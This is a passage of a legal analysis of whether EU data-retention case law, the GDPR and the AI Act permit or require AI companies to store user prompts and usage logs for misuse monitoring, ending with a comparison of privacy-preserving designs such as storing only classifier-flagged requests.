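The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency with access to classified files, carried out the closest examination of a single programme. Under that programme, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected the call records of a large part of the population in bulk from phone companies and kept them for five years. In January 2014, the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the US in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown terrorism suspect once in seven years, but he wasn't planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

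Two of the board's five members opposed its recommendation to end the programme. The board's findings also concern a government database used against terrorism, a rare crime, so they don't show that carriers' logs are useless in an ordinary fraud or murder case. But they are a reason not to trust an agency's general assurance that a bulk archive is vital. The board reached its conclusion by reviewing individual cases, and nobody outside the AI companies has been able to do that for stored prompts.

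European judges haven't required statistical evidence that retention helps law enforcement. In *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, said it had no doubt that tracing telecom traffic could be considerably important to law enforcement, although nobody had demonstrated this with data. Weak evidence may therefore be a bigger problem for a retention law in parliament than in court.

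### The judgment of 8 April 2014

Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, challenged Ireland's retention rules in Dublin. In Austria, the provincial government of Carinthia and more than 11,000 people brought similar cases. Courts in both countries asked the CJEU whether the directive was valid under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The judges first considered how the directive interfered with the rights to private life and data protection. They found that it did so once by making companies keep the data, even if nobody ever looked at it, and again by giving authorities access. The CJEU considered the interference particularly serious. According to its fact sheet, *Protection of personal data* (2024), the data showed whom people communicated with, by what means, when, from where and how often. Companies also kept the data without telling customers, which the judges thought likely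 to make people feel they were under constant surveillance.

The court next considered whether the directive violated the *essence* of these rights. Governments can limit a Charter right for a good reason, but they can't take away its core for any reason. The judges held that the directive left the essence of privacy intact because it didn't let anyone learn the content of communications as such, and the essence of data protection intact because providers had to follow certain principles of data protection and security. Much of the legal argument over compulsory storage of AI prompts would depend on the one-sentence finding about content.

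The directive also had the legitimate aim of protecting public security by fighting serious crime. The judges accepted that the records could help investigators.

The directive failed the last test, *proportionality*, which requires a measure to be suitable, strictly necessary and balanced against its aim. The broadest objection was that the directive covered everyone. It interfered with the rights of "practically the entire European population", words the English High Court later quoted in *Davis & Ors v SSHD*. It applied to people without even a remote link to serious crime, and it didn't limit retention to a period, area or group of people in which a crime was likely.

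The directive also made no exception for people bound by professional secrecy, such as lawyers and doctors. A phone company can leave a law firm's number out of its records. An AI operator could likewise exempt the firm's account, but it wouldn't know from metadata that another customer had pasted a letter from that firm into a request.

The directive contained almost no rules on access. It left each country to define serious crime, and it set no objective criterion to limit how many officials could see the data. It also didn't require a court or an independent body to approve access beforehand.

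The retention periods were too crude. Every category of data had to be kept for at least six months, however useful it was likely to be. Countries could choose any period from six months to two years without applying an objective test of what was strictly necessary.

The final defects concerned security. The directive let providers consider cost when deciding how well to protect the data, and it didn't ensure that they irreversibly destroyed the data at the end of the retention period. It also didn't require them to keep the data in the EU, so it didn't fully ensure the oversight by an independent authority that the Charter requires.

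The judges didn't say which of these defects would have been enough on its own to invalidate the directive. A government could therefore read the judgment as a list of problems to fix and try again with stricter access rules and better security.

### What a government may still require

The UK passed a new retention law within months of the 2014 judgment, and two members of parliament challenged it in the *Davis* case. The CJEU heard that case together with one from Sweden, where the carrier Tele2 had told its regulator that it would stop keeping the data six days after the 2014 judgment, and the regulator had ordered it to continue. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court held that EU countries can't make carriers keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even with good safeguards on access to the data.

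The judges could still review national retention laws after the Data Retention Directive was declared invalid, because those laws were exceptions to the ePrivacy Directive's rule of confidentiality. The CJEU has repeatedly said that the exception must not become the rule.

Several governments complained that they had lost a tool they needed. The CJEU responded in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) with a graded system, refined in later cases, in which how much retention is allowed depends on how revealing the data is and how serious the threat is.

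| What a government may order | Main purpose | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping everyone's traffic and location data | A serious threat to national security that is real and present or foreseeable | Limited in time; review by a court or independent body |
| Keeping traffic and location data for certain groups or places | Serious crime and serious threats to public security | Objective, non-discriminatory criteria; limited in time |
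| Keeping everyone's source IP addresses | Serious crime; any crime if the data is strictly separated | No longer than strictly necessary |
| Keeping every user's civil identity | Any crime | No fixed time limit |
| "Quick freeze" of data that a provider already has | Serious crime and national security | A specified period; judicial review |

The situation in the first row is less exceptional in practice than it looks. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that French authorities have affirmed a national-security threat continuously since 1994. France's highest courts accept this threat as a basis for general retention, while critics say doing so turns the exception into the rule.

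A man convicted of murder in Ireland brought the next important case, *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (April 2022), because police had used his phone records. The judges held that even very serious crime can't be treated like a threat to national security. They also held that police can't search data kept for national security to solve ordinary serious crimes, since that would make the limit on retention pointless. But they allowed a quick freeze to extend beyond the suspect to a victim and the victim's social or professional circle.

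*SpaceNet* (September 2022) is probably the most useful of these cases for AI logs, because it concerned short retention periods. Germany had required carriers to keep traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four, with strong security and exemptions for some counselling lines. The CJEU still held that this was general and indiscriminate retention. Several AI companies store prompts for 30 days, which is close to four weeks, so a government that made this practice law couldn't defend it by arguing that the period is short.

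The *Hadopi* judgment (2024) loosened the rules. Hadopi, a French anti-piracy agency, wanted to match the IP addresses of suspected file-sharers with their names. The judges allowed a general duty to keep IP addresses, even for minor offences, if the law ensures a "watertight separation" from other data, so that nobody can combine the records to draw precise conclusions about a person's private life.

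Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning goes. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says it can't justify general retention of traffic and location data. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the CJEU, disagreed in a September 2026 opinion on a Belgian retention law. According to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would allow general retention of all these categories under strict conditions, provided that technical barriers kept them apart throughout retention. He thought the Belgian law should fail because it had no such barriers. His opinion isn't binding, and the court will rule later.

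Under these rules, a government could probably require AI companies to keep account data and, for a limited time, network addresses. It is less clear whether it could require them to keep request times, model names and token counts. An ordinary AI usage log usually reveals less than a phone bill, so a government could argue that keeping it interferes less with privacy. That argument would be weak if the log also included tool names or subject labels assigned by a router. No court appears to have ruled on either kind of log.

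Watertight separation would also be awkward to build. The sample log puts the account, the address, the time and the model in one record. An operator has to combine accounts with token counts to bill customers, and it links accounts through shared addresses to find fraud. A separate statutory archive could keep the fields apart, but the company's working records would still combine them.

### The EU's new initiative

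The EU has had no common retention law since 2014. Austria, Romania, Slovenia and the Netherlands have no general duty to keep data for criminal investigations, while Italy in effect requires six years for organised crime and terrorism. Police complain that data is deleted before they can ask for it, and companies complain that the rules differ from country to country.

In June 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced that it would assess the case for updating the EU's data retention rules. It planned to finish by March 2026 and said a proposal could follow by the end of June. In July 2026, *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reported that the assessment was still unpublished and that a proposal had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations. The Commission appears to have made no proposal by early December.

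A new law would apply to AI companies only if its list of services covered them. Governments mainly want to add messaging apps, because only three percent of digital messages are now sent as SMS or MMS, according to the German technology news site Heise. But TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* also lists hosting providers, file sharing and cloud storage among the services under discussion. Heise reports that most member states want the broadest possible scope and the ability to adapt the list to future technology. Such a list could eventually cover a platform like Amazon Bedrock, even if nobody drafting it had AI in mind.

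Others want a narrower law. The Data Protection Board has warned against imposing retention on all present and future handlers of data. Microsoft, which would be directly affected, has asked the Commission to limit any retention duty to basic subscriber information and traffic data that providers already hold, and to consider exempting services sold to businesses. That exemption could exclude much of the trade in AI models, including the insurance software in the earlier example. The Commission's initiative concerns non-content data, which excludes prompts.

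Germany may act first. Its government has proposed requiring internet access providers to keep IP addresses and certain port numbers for three months, with a quick freeze for some other data. The bill was before the Bundestag, the German parliament, in mid-November 2026, when the Piratenpartei's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026) urged lawmakers to reject it.

The bill places no duty on AI companies, but it would make their logs more useful to police. An IP address in an AI log doesn't identify the user by itself, and an access provider may give the same address to many customers in turn. If the provider had to record who used the address and when, police could take the address and exact time from the AI log and get the customer's name from the provider.

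The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, already lets police use targeted preservation across borders. Authorities in one member state can order a service provider in another to preserve or hand over electronic evidence. The regulation covers communications services and services for which data storage is a defining feature. A chatbot with saved conversations seems to fit the second category better than an API with zero data retention.

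### Would a duty to keep prompts touch the essence of privacy?

If the 2006 directive left the essence of privacy intact because companies kept no content, a law that made them keep prompts might violate that essence. The best support for this reading is *Schrems I* (2015), a case that began when Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained that Facebook sent his data to the US, where intelligence agencies could access it. The CJEU held that a law giving authorities access "on a generalised basis to the content of electronic communications" compromises the essence of the right to private life.

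*Schrems I* concerned access, however, and a retention law could limit access strictly. For example, a law could make AI companies keep every prompt for 30 days but let police open one person's prompts only with a judge's approval. The authorities would then have no generalised access. Their power would be roughly the same as their existing power to seize a suspect's letters, except that the law would also have ensured that the prompts still existed. A government could reasonably argue that this leaves the essence of the right intact.

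Even if the government won that argument, it would probably still lose where the purpose is fighting ordinary crime. The CJEU has ruled that keeping everyone's traffic data for ten weeks is disproportionate, and a chatbot history can contain a person's own account of their illnesses, debts and marital problems. It would be odd for the court to accept more storage of more revealing data for the same purpose.

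Whether compulsory storage of prompts compromises the essence of the right to privacy would matter more in a national-security emergency. The CJEU lets a government order general retention of metadata when it faces a serious threat to national security, but no emergency could justify storing prompts if doing so compromised that essence. Otherwise, a government could seek compulsory storage after, for example, a terrorist attack planned with a chatbot, and the judges would have to weigh the danger against the intrusion.

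A more careful law might require companies to keep only the prompts that a classifier flagged, but the software would have to scan everyone's requests to find them. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the CJEU ruled that a law may make carriers run automated analysis on all their traffic data only for national security and only for a limited time. The criteria had to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person had to review each positive result. In the earlier hypothetical example, a classifier produced about 50,000 flags a day for 45 real attacks. A government would struggle to show that this classifier is reliable, or to find enough people to review its flags.

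### Carriers, hosts and parties

A phone company carries words between two people and doesn't need to understand them. An AI company receives a prompt because the customer wants its model to respond to the content. The company is therefore the other party to the exchange, much like a bank that receives a client's letter and may normally keep it. So the ePrivacy rule against storage by outsiders fits AI companies badly. The directive defines a user as a natural person, so taken literally the rule might treat a company as an outsider to messages it receives, but nobody reads it as forbidding companies to keep the mail that people send them.

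The argument works best when a customer uses a developer's own chatbot, and is less convincing for companies further down the chain. Cloudflare, which decrypts some of OpenAI's traffic and passes it on, looks rather like a carrier. AWS runs the model on Bedrock for a software firm, and the claims handler may not know AWS is involved. Dubois, whose diagnosis is in the letter, isn't a party to any of these exchanges and never chose to tell an AI company anything.

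Calling an AI company a party wouldn't exempt a government from the case law, though. *La Quadrature du Net* also concerned French rules for hosting companies, which store material for others and aren't necessarily carriers. According to the CJEU's fact sheet, the court held that the GDPR, read together with the Charter, rules out national laws that require hosting providers to generally and indiscriminately keep personal data relating to their services. A compute operator that stores and processes its customers' data is closer to a hosting company than to a phone company. The court might treat the two differently, but it would probably start from the same objection to keeping everybody's data in advance.

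The telecom comparison is therefore likely to be too strict for an AI log that holds only usage metadata. The 2006 directive never required carriers to record what people said, so the comparison is too lenient for prompts.

### Legal duties and company policies

The retention cases limit what governments can order. The Charter binds EU institutions, and it binds member states when they apply EU law. *Digital Rights Ireland* concerned a duty that the EU had imposed. Anthropic's 30-day rule for its most capable models is a company policy, so a customer can't have it struck down because it covers everyone, including people with no link to any crime. The GDPR does apply to the policy, and it limits the purposes for which a company can use personal data and how long the company can store it.

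| Rule from the cases | A duty in a law or licence | A company's own policy |
|---|---|---|
| No general retention of traffic data to fight crime | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Objective criteria for whose data to keep and how long | Applies | Doesn't apply as such; the GDPR has its own tests |
| Independent approval before police get revealing data | Applies | Can limit police demands, but not the company's own reviewers |
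| No police use of the data for a less important aim | Applies | Doesn't apply as such; the GDPR limits new purposes |
| Storage inside the EU | Applies to retained telecom data | No general duty |

In the third row, applying the rule on independent approval to an AI company is an inference, because the judges developed the rule for data held by communications providers. But the rule exists because officials shouldn't decide alone to look into someone's private life, and that reason applies at least as strongly to prompts.

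Data stored by private companies can still serve the state. After the NSA disclosures, some in the US proposed leaving bulk call records with the phone companies instead of the government, and Congress largely adopted this approach in 2015. In *Human Rights in the Digital Age*, Fabbrini argues that *Digital Rights Ireland* shows such a move would not by itself protect privacy. Private companies had held the European records all along, and the CJEU still found a serious interference with privacy.

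Fabbrini's point holds when a law makes the company keep the records, but the case law has a gap when a company keeps them by choice. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, opposes a new retention law partly because police can already obtain a great deal of data that companies keep for commercial reasons. This should worry AI users too, because if every large provider stored prompts for 30 days under its own terms, investigators with a valid order could search an archive that a European government probably couldn't have required providers to create.

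A government can't exploit this gap by leaving the details to companies. Szpunar objected to the Belgian law partly because it let providers extend the retention period and, in some circumstances, decide which data they needed to keep. He thought this made the law too unclear to protect anyone against abuse. A licence for large data centres would face the same problem if it required operators to keep "appropriate" records or risk closure for keeping too few. The operators would choose what to store, but under a duty imposed by the state, so the retention cases would very likely apply.

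## GDPR storage limits and laws that require logs

Most of the case law on government retention doesn't apply to a company that keeps prompts by choice, but the GDPR does, and it limits how long anyone may hold personal data. From December 2027, another EU law, the AI Act, will require some businesses to keep logs of their AI systems for at least six months. The conflict between the two laws is limited, because the AI Act mostly requires a record of events and mentions the input itself in only one case.

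### What storage limitation requires

The *storage limitation* principle in Article 5(1)(e) of the European Union's GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016) lets a company keep data in a form that identifies people for "no longer than is necessary" for the purposes it processes the data for. It allows longer storage solely for public-interest archiving, research or statistics, with safeguards. Recital 39, part of the law's explanatory introduction, limits the period to the "strict minimum", as Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, notes in *The principle of retention limitation*. Under the recital, companies should also set dates for erasing the data or reviewing whether they still need it.

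The GDPR's storage limit covers only data that can be linked to a person, so an operator can keep the platform's daily token total indefinitely. A history filed under "user 5821" is still personal data if the operator has a list linking that number to a name.

Storage limitation is easy to confuse with three other GDPR rules.

| Rule | What it limits | In the claims example |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation, Article 5(1)(c) | How much data a company holds | A billing log needs the letter's length, not its text |
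| Purpose limitation, Article 5(1)(b) | What the company does with the data | Prompts stored to catch malware can't simply become advertising data |
| Storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e) | How long the data identifies people | The text must go once the safety check no longer needs it |
| Right to erasure, Article 17 | What a person can have deleted | Dubois can ask a company to delete the letter |

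According to Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Storage Limitation (Article 5(1)(e) GDPR)*, a company's duty to delete data applies even if Dubois doesn't request it, and the company may not store data as a precaution for unspecified future purposes. The right to erasure adds little protection when companies keep logs only briefly. A company has a month to answer a request, so it may delete a 30-day log before anyone reads the request, and Dubois would first have to find out which companies held the letter.

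The CJEU applied the GDPR's storage limit to a forgotten copy in *Digi* (2022). After a technical fault, a Hungarian internet provider copied customer records into a test database and didn't delete it after the tests. An ethical hacker accessed the database about a year and a half later. The court accepted that testing could be compatible with the original purpose, but ruled that the provider couldn't keep the copy once testing had finished. AI companies also make copies for debugging and evaluation, and a promise to delete the main log offers little protection if those copies have no deletion date.

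### Proving that a window is needed

The GDPR doesn't specify how many days a company may keep personal data, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission confirms in *How long should personal data be held to meet the obligations imposed*. The company has to choose a period for each purpose, and Article 5(2) requires it to be able to show that it complies. An operator that stores prompts for 30 days therefore needs to be able to explain to a regulator why 14 days wouldn't be enough.

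An operator could choose a retention period by checking how old the evidence was in past investigations. Suppose, with invented figures, that it confirmed 200 cases of misuse last year. Its investigators needed nothing older than a week in 150 of them, and nothing older than two weeks in 184. Cutting the retention period from 30 days to 14 would have put the other 16 cases at risk. The longer period would be easy to defend if those cases were planned attacks on hospitals, but not if they were people reselling discounted accounts.

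With this method, an operator that deletes everything after 30 days can't find out what a 45-day-old prompt would have shown. The EU's figures on police requests for phone records had the same flaw. But the operator bears the burden of proof, so it can't use its ignorance to justify keeping more data.

Courts can also set a specific time limit on storage. The German credit agency SCHUFA kept records of people's release from bankruptcy debts for three years, although the public register deleted them after six months. In 2023 the CJEU ruled that the agency couldn't keep them longer than the register did.

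### Who has to justify the storage

The GDPR puts most duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A *processor* handles data on the controller's behalf. Under Article 28, a processor may act only on documented instructions, unless EU or member-state law requires otherwise, and must delete or return the data when the service ends.

In the claims example, the insurer is the controller, the software firm is its processor, and the compute operator is usually a further processor. If the insurer gives instructions to delete the letter as soon as the model has answered, the operator cannot choose to keep it.

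An operator that stores the letter to protect its own service is probably a controller for the stored copy, even though it was a processor while it ran the model on the letter. Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides the purpose and means of some processing counts as the controller for it. Anthropic decided both when it required 30 days of storage for its most capable models, and customers who objected could only decline the models or seek an exemption.

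An operator might reply that safety monitoring is part of the service, so the customer instructs the operator to do it by signing the contract. This is plausible for detecting thieves who use the insurer's key, but much less plausible for searching the insurer's prompts for signs of weapons research or model copying. The insurer never asked for those searches and gains little from them.

As a controller, the operator needs its own legal basis for storing the letter and can't rely on the insurer's reasons for having it. With some exceptions, it also has to tell people about the storage and answer requests about their data. The insurer needs a lawful reason to pass Dubois's diagnosis to a company that will use it for its own purposes. A data-centre landlord that can't read any of the data is probably neither a controller nor a processor.

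### Legitimate interests

Companies that store prompts for safety will mostly rely on *legitimate interests*, one of the six legal bases in Article 6. The company must have a real and lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. People can also object on grounds relating to their own situation.

Detecting misuse easily passes the first part. The GDPR's recitals mention fraud prevention and network security, and the European Data Protection Board's December 2024 opinion on AI models gave improving threat detection as a possible legitimate interest.

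Necessity is harder to show. OpenAI still offers zero data retention (ZDR) on its most advanced models, so a regulator could ask Anthropic why it needs an archive when a competitor manages without one. Anthropic has to demonstrate necessity, and the lack of published miss rates makes that more difficult, though a regulator could see the figures in confidence.

The balancing step depends heavily on details such as who can open the archive and what customers know about it. A log that a few approved reviewers can open after a warning is easier to defend than the same log open to hundreds of contractors.

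An AI company generally can't justify keeping records longer by saying that police might want them. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU held that a commercial company can't, in principle, treat helping the police to prevent and prosecute crime as its own legitimate interest. An AI company may still keep records to protect its service, and police may later obtain them.

### Legal obligations and foreign licences

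A company can also store data when the law requires it to. Article 6(3) limits this legal basis to obligations in EU or member-state law, which must serve a public interest and be proportionate. A licence condition imposed by France or Germany could qualify if it complied with the Charter case law on general retention, but one imposed by the United States or the UK could not.

Suppose the US licensed large data centres on condition that operators keep all prompts for a year. The GDPR would usually be irrelevant to an American data centre that served only Americans. But if a global operator handled the Dubois letter and the insurer told it to delete the letter, Article 28 would let the operator disobey only if EU or member-state law required it to keep the letter, so the US licence condition would not be enough. If it kept the letter anyway, it would become a controller and would need another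 legal basis.

The operator could argue that it has a legitimate interest in obeying American law. It would have to weigh that interest against the rights of patients in Europe, who had no vote on the licence. On that basis, it would be hard to justify keeping a year of everyone's prompts, but easier to justify keeping a month of token counts. If the licence also requires disclosure, Article 48 is a further obstacle because it generally denies recognition to foreign orders for data unless they rest on an international agreement, though the GDPR's other grounds for transfer may still apply.

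The practical solution is to separate European traffic. The sample log's region field could help, but it records the data centre's location rather than the user's, and a French patient's letter can easily reach a server in Virginia. A non-EU government that wanted a logging requirement global operators could comply with would do better to ask for limited metadata, or to agree the terms with the EU first.

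### Health data inside prompts

Article 9 prohibits companies from processing data on matters such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation unless one of its exceptions applies. Legitimate interests are not one of those exceptions. An operator that stores the oncologist's letter therefore needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9.

The insurer can use the exceptions more easily than the operator can. It can argue that it needs the diagnosis to handle a legal claim. The operator could use the same exception to keep a prompt as evidence against an attacker, but could hardly use it to keep the harmless letters stored alongside that prompt. Explicit consent won't work either, because Dubois has never dealt with the operator. The exception for substantial public interest also requires a basis in EU or member-state law.

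The CJEU reads the prohibition on processing sensitive data broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it counted online orders of pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even without a prescription. In the *Meta* case, it held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, whether or not the company wanted that item. A 30-day archive of every prompt closely resembles such a mixed set.

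The operator's best reply comes from *GC and Others* (2019), a case about search engines, but the comparison is probably too weak to justify an archive of hospital traffic. The judges let a search engine, which can't avoid indexing some sensitive pages, deal with them within the limits of its role, after a person asks for a link to be removed. An AI operator doesn't seek out diagnoses either, but it creates a new store of confidential text, while a search engine points to pages that somebody else has published.

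The legal objection to storing prompts is therefore strongest for the customers that relied on ZDR. Keeping only metadata doesn't always resolve it, because a log entry showing that a named person used an addiction-counselling app may itself be health data.

### Logs under the AI Act

The AI Act requires logging only for *high-risk* systems. These include AI used to select job applicants or price health insurance, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. A tool that only summarises letters for a claims handler is probably not high-risk.

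Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 makes the *provider*, the business that supplies the system under its own name, keep these logs. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out these rules for deployers.

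None of these articles is aimed specifically at compute operators. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank on software that uses another company's model to screen job applicants. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they explain that the business that builds the high-risk system is responsible for compliance, although it depends on the model's supplier for much of the information. That business could meet the logging duty by keeping records on its own server while the model runs elsewhere under zero data retention (ZDR).

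The logging duties haven't started. They were due in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, but the European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation took effect on 27 July. Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a recruitment tool launched in 2027 could avoid the logging duty for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

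Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the wording of Article 12 is unchanged. The Commission can now relax Articles 12 and 19 for some products whose own safety rules already give equal protection. That power does not cover Article 26, so hospitals and other deployers would still have to keep logs for at least six months.

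### Events or content

The European Commission's *Article 12* refers to "events" but does not specify whether an event includes the prompt. The log must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and monitor how it works once it is in use. The article sets minimum log contents for one type of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras used to find wanted people in a crowd. Those logs must contain the times of use, the database searched, the people who verified the result and "the input data for which the search has led to a match".

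Even here, the minimum covers only matches, so the operator doesn't have to log the faces of passers-by who matched nobody. If "events" always included the input, the legislators would have had no reason to mention it separately. The better reading is that the Act doesn't generally require companies to keep content, although a particular system may need to keep some.

Guidance for engineers tends to recommend more logging. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), lists common log fields, which include the system's outputs but only the identification, source and type of its inputs. In the guide's example of an insulin system, the log records each dose and the patient's blood glucose before and after, so a log of events alone can still be a medical record. In another example, a face scanner for clocking in at work stores an image of the face. That may go further than the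 law requires, because the minimum list covers systems that identify people without their active participation, and an employee who looks into a scanner is actively participating.

appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests using a log of each model call to find inputs that made a system misbehave. For that, somebody has to be able to get back to the input, but it needn't be in the log. An insurer already keeps the oncologist's letter in its claims file. The log could hold the document's number, the model version and a *hash*, a short code computed from the file that would reveal a later change. When the insurer deleted the letter, no second copy would survive elsewhere.

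This doesn't work for text that exists nowhere else. If a high-risk triage chatbot misses a heart attack, an investigator can't find out why without reading the symptoms the patient described to it. The hospital would have a good case for keeping such conversations, but the company that rents it the chips would not.

Under Articles 19 and 26(6), data protection law also takes precedence over the six-month minimum, and the omnibus confirms that the AI Act generally doesn't affect the GDPR. The new Article 4a expressly allows companies to process sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions that include deletion. The logging articles contain no such permission, so a company can't assume that they authorise keeping sensitive data, such as diagnoses, for six months.

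### Orders to keep data

The AI omnibus lets the Commission's AI Office order a business, under Article 75a, to retain "all data and documents" needed to assess whether it complies with the Act. These could include the content of requests. The power covers certain systems that the Office supervises, including many in which one company makes both the model and the application, such as a developer's own chatbot.

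Such an order resembles targeted preservation, but the target is a company. If the AI Office suspected that a chatbot was manipulating its users, it might consider every conversation relevant, and a single order could then cover millions of people who had done nothing wrong. The AI Office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act, and it must respect the Charter. Those limits don't stop litigants or police from requesting the same chats from the company while it holds them.

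The omnibus also encourages companies to look for one kind of misuse. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans systems that foreseeably produce child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. A recital lists abuse detection as one possible safeguard and says that any tracking of misuse must fully comply with privacy law. The recital doesn't mention a retention period, and a provider can block such images with real-time checks, so the ban is hard to read as a legal obligation to store prompts.

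### Regulators' guidance and the pending GDPR changes

A European Data Protection Board task force on ChatGPT reported in May 2024 that OpenAI couldn't pass its GDPR duties to users by making them responsible for what they typed. By the same reasoning, an operator that stores diagnoses is responsible for them even if it told customers not to send any. The task force also wanted users to be told clearly when their chats might be used for training, but it set no retention period for chats. Hamburg's regulator, in a 2023 checklist for employers, advised turning off both training and saved chat history.

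The GDPR may soon change. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 in a separate part of the omnibus package, and the Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the current definition of personal data, add standards for replacing names with codes, and make AI training easier. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) describes this position as opening personal data to AI training at the expense of privacy.

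In *AI*, the privacy group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, accused governments of creating "massive loopholes for AI". It also wrote that they had "passed" the change, but the Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, so operators have to plan under the existing rules for now. Even a generous exception for training wouldn't automatically cover storage for abuse monitoring, because that is a different purpose.

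### 30 days, six months or two years

The table applies these rules to a hypothetical compute operator that serves European businesses and stores records for its own purposes. The last row instead covers a customer that uses a high-risk system. The verdicts are judgments about how the law would probably apply, not legal rulings.

| Record and purpose | 30 days | 6 months | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
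| All content, to compare requests | Arguable; weak for health data | Reject | Reject |
| Content of a confirmed violation, to investigate it and defend a ban | Justified | Justified while the case is open | Only for a serious case or a live dispute |
| Unreviewed flags, to spot repeated warnings | Justified | Weak | Reject |
| Confirmed flags, to recognise returning offenders | Justified | Justified | Justified for serious misuse |
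| Exact usage metadata, to find fraud and stolen keys | Justified | Coarser copy only | Reject |
| Billing records, to settle disputes and pay tax | Justified | Justified | Invoices and totals only |
| Event logs of a high-risk system, from December 2027 | Too short | Legal minimum | Only if the system's purpose needs it |

To justify keeping the content of all requests, the operator can argue that slow attacks take weeks to recognise. This argument gets weaker each month, because the archive grows while fewer investigations need the oldest prompts. After six months, the operator would hold about six times as much of other people's confidential text as after one month, and would probably catch only a few extra cases.

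False alarms weaken the case for storing flagged content for a long time. The classifier in the earlier example wrongly flagged about 50,000 requests a day and correctly flagged 45. Over two years, an operator that kept them all would accumulate about 36.5 million harmless requests and 33,000 malicious ones. Under Recital 39, as reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, companies should also take every reasonable step to correct or delete inaccurate data, and the label "possible malware" is inaccurate for nearly everyone in that archive. Two years is defensible for violations that a person has confirmed, so Anthropic's limit of up to two years for flagged sessions would be easier to justify if it depended on such a review.

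An operator can reasonably keep a confirmed misuse label longer than the prompt it is based on, because the label can stop a banned customer from returning under a new name. The label can also cause someone to lose access to a tool they need for work, so the operator should let people contest it and keep enough evidence to respond to them for as long as it relies on the label.

Exact usage metadata is most useful soon after a theft or a burst of fake accounts, so a coarser copy should be enough after about a month. Tax law often requires companies to keep invoices for years, which counts as a legal obligation under the GDPR, but an invoice needs only the monthly total, not the time and token count of each request.

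A recruitment system's high-risk log might reasonably be kept for two years if rejected applicants had that long to sue. The employer would need the applicant's score, the model version and a reference to the CV, and would have to keep the CV itself for as long as a claim was possible. The employer's need for these records would not justify the compute operator keeping a copy.

An operator cannot follow these periods if it keeps everything in a single record, as in the sample log. It would have to store the prompt, the classifier's label and the billing fields separately, each with its own deletion date, and apply the same dates to its backups.

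## Ways to check content without leaving it with the operator

Several designs fall between keeping all content and keeping only metadata. An operator that stores prompts, labels and billing fields separately can put them in different places or let someone else hold the most sensitive part. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system that lets the customer hold the prompts while software searches them for misuse.

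| Design | Where the content sits | Who can unlock it | What the operator learns | Who reviews a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged content only | Operator's storage | Operator | The flagged text | Operator's software or staff |
| Summaries or labels | Nowhere, once the summary exists | Nobody | The summary or label | Operator's staff, without the text |
| Customer-held storage | Customer's cloud account | Customer and the scanning software | A label, or possibly nothing | Customer's staff |
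| Attested hardware | Protected memory or encrypted storage | Only approved software | Whatever that software releases | Depends on what it releases |
| Fingerprinted logs | Customer's storage | Customer | A code that can't be turned back into text | An investigator, after an incident |
| Targeted preservation | Operator's storage, for named accounts | Operator | The text from those accounts | Operator's staff or police |

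### Keeping only what a classifier flags

The simplest change is to store a request only if a classifier flags it. AWS does this for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, then runs further automated checks on the flagged traffic for up to 30 days. With the invented figures used earlier, a platform would store about 50,000 of its 50 million daily requests, or 0.8 GB of text instead of 800 GB. The other 99.9 percent of requests would leave no copy for a thief or a litigant to obtain.

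The operator holds the keys to the content that is kept, so customers have to trust its staff. They also depend on the classifier's accuracy, since a false alarm could put the oncologist's letter in an archive of suspicious material.

The main weakness is that the operator doesn't keep requests the classifier misses. Suppose a thief steals the software firm's API key and spends two weeks probing a hospital's network in small, ordinary-looking steps. The operator might store only the last step and be unable to recover the others. It could hold all traffic for a day and, when the classifier flags a request, keep the rest of that day's session. This would give investigators the context of a quick theft, but not of the two-week one.

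### Keeping a summary instead of the text

An operator can also delete the text and keep a description of it. Anthropic built Clio, an early example published in December 2024, to show how people used Claude without analysts reading their conversations.

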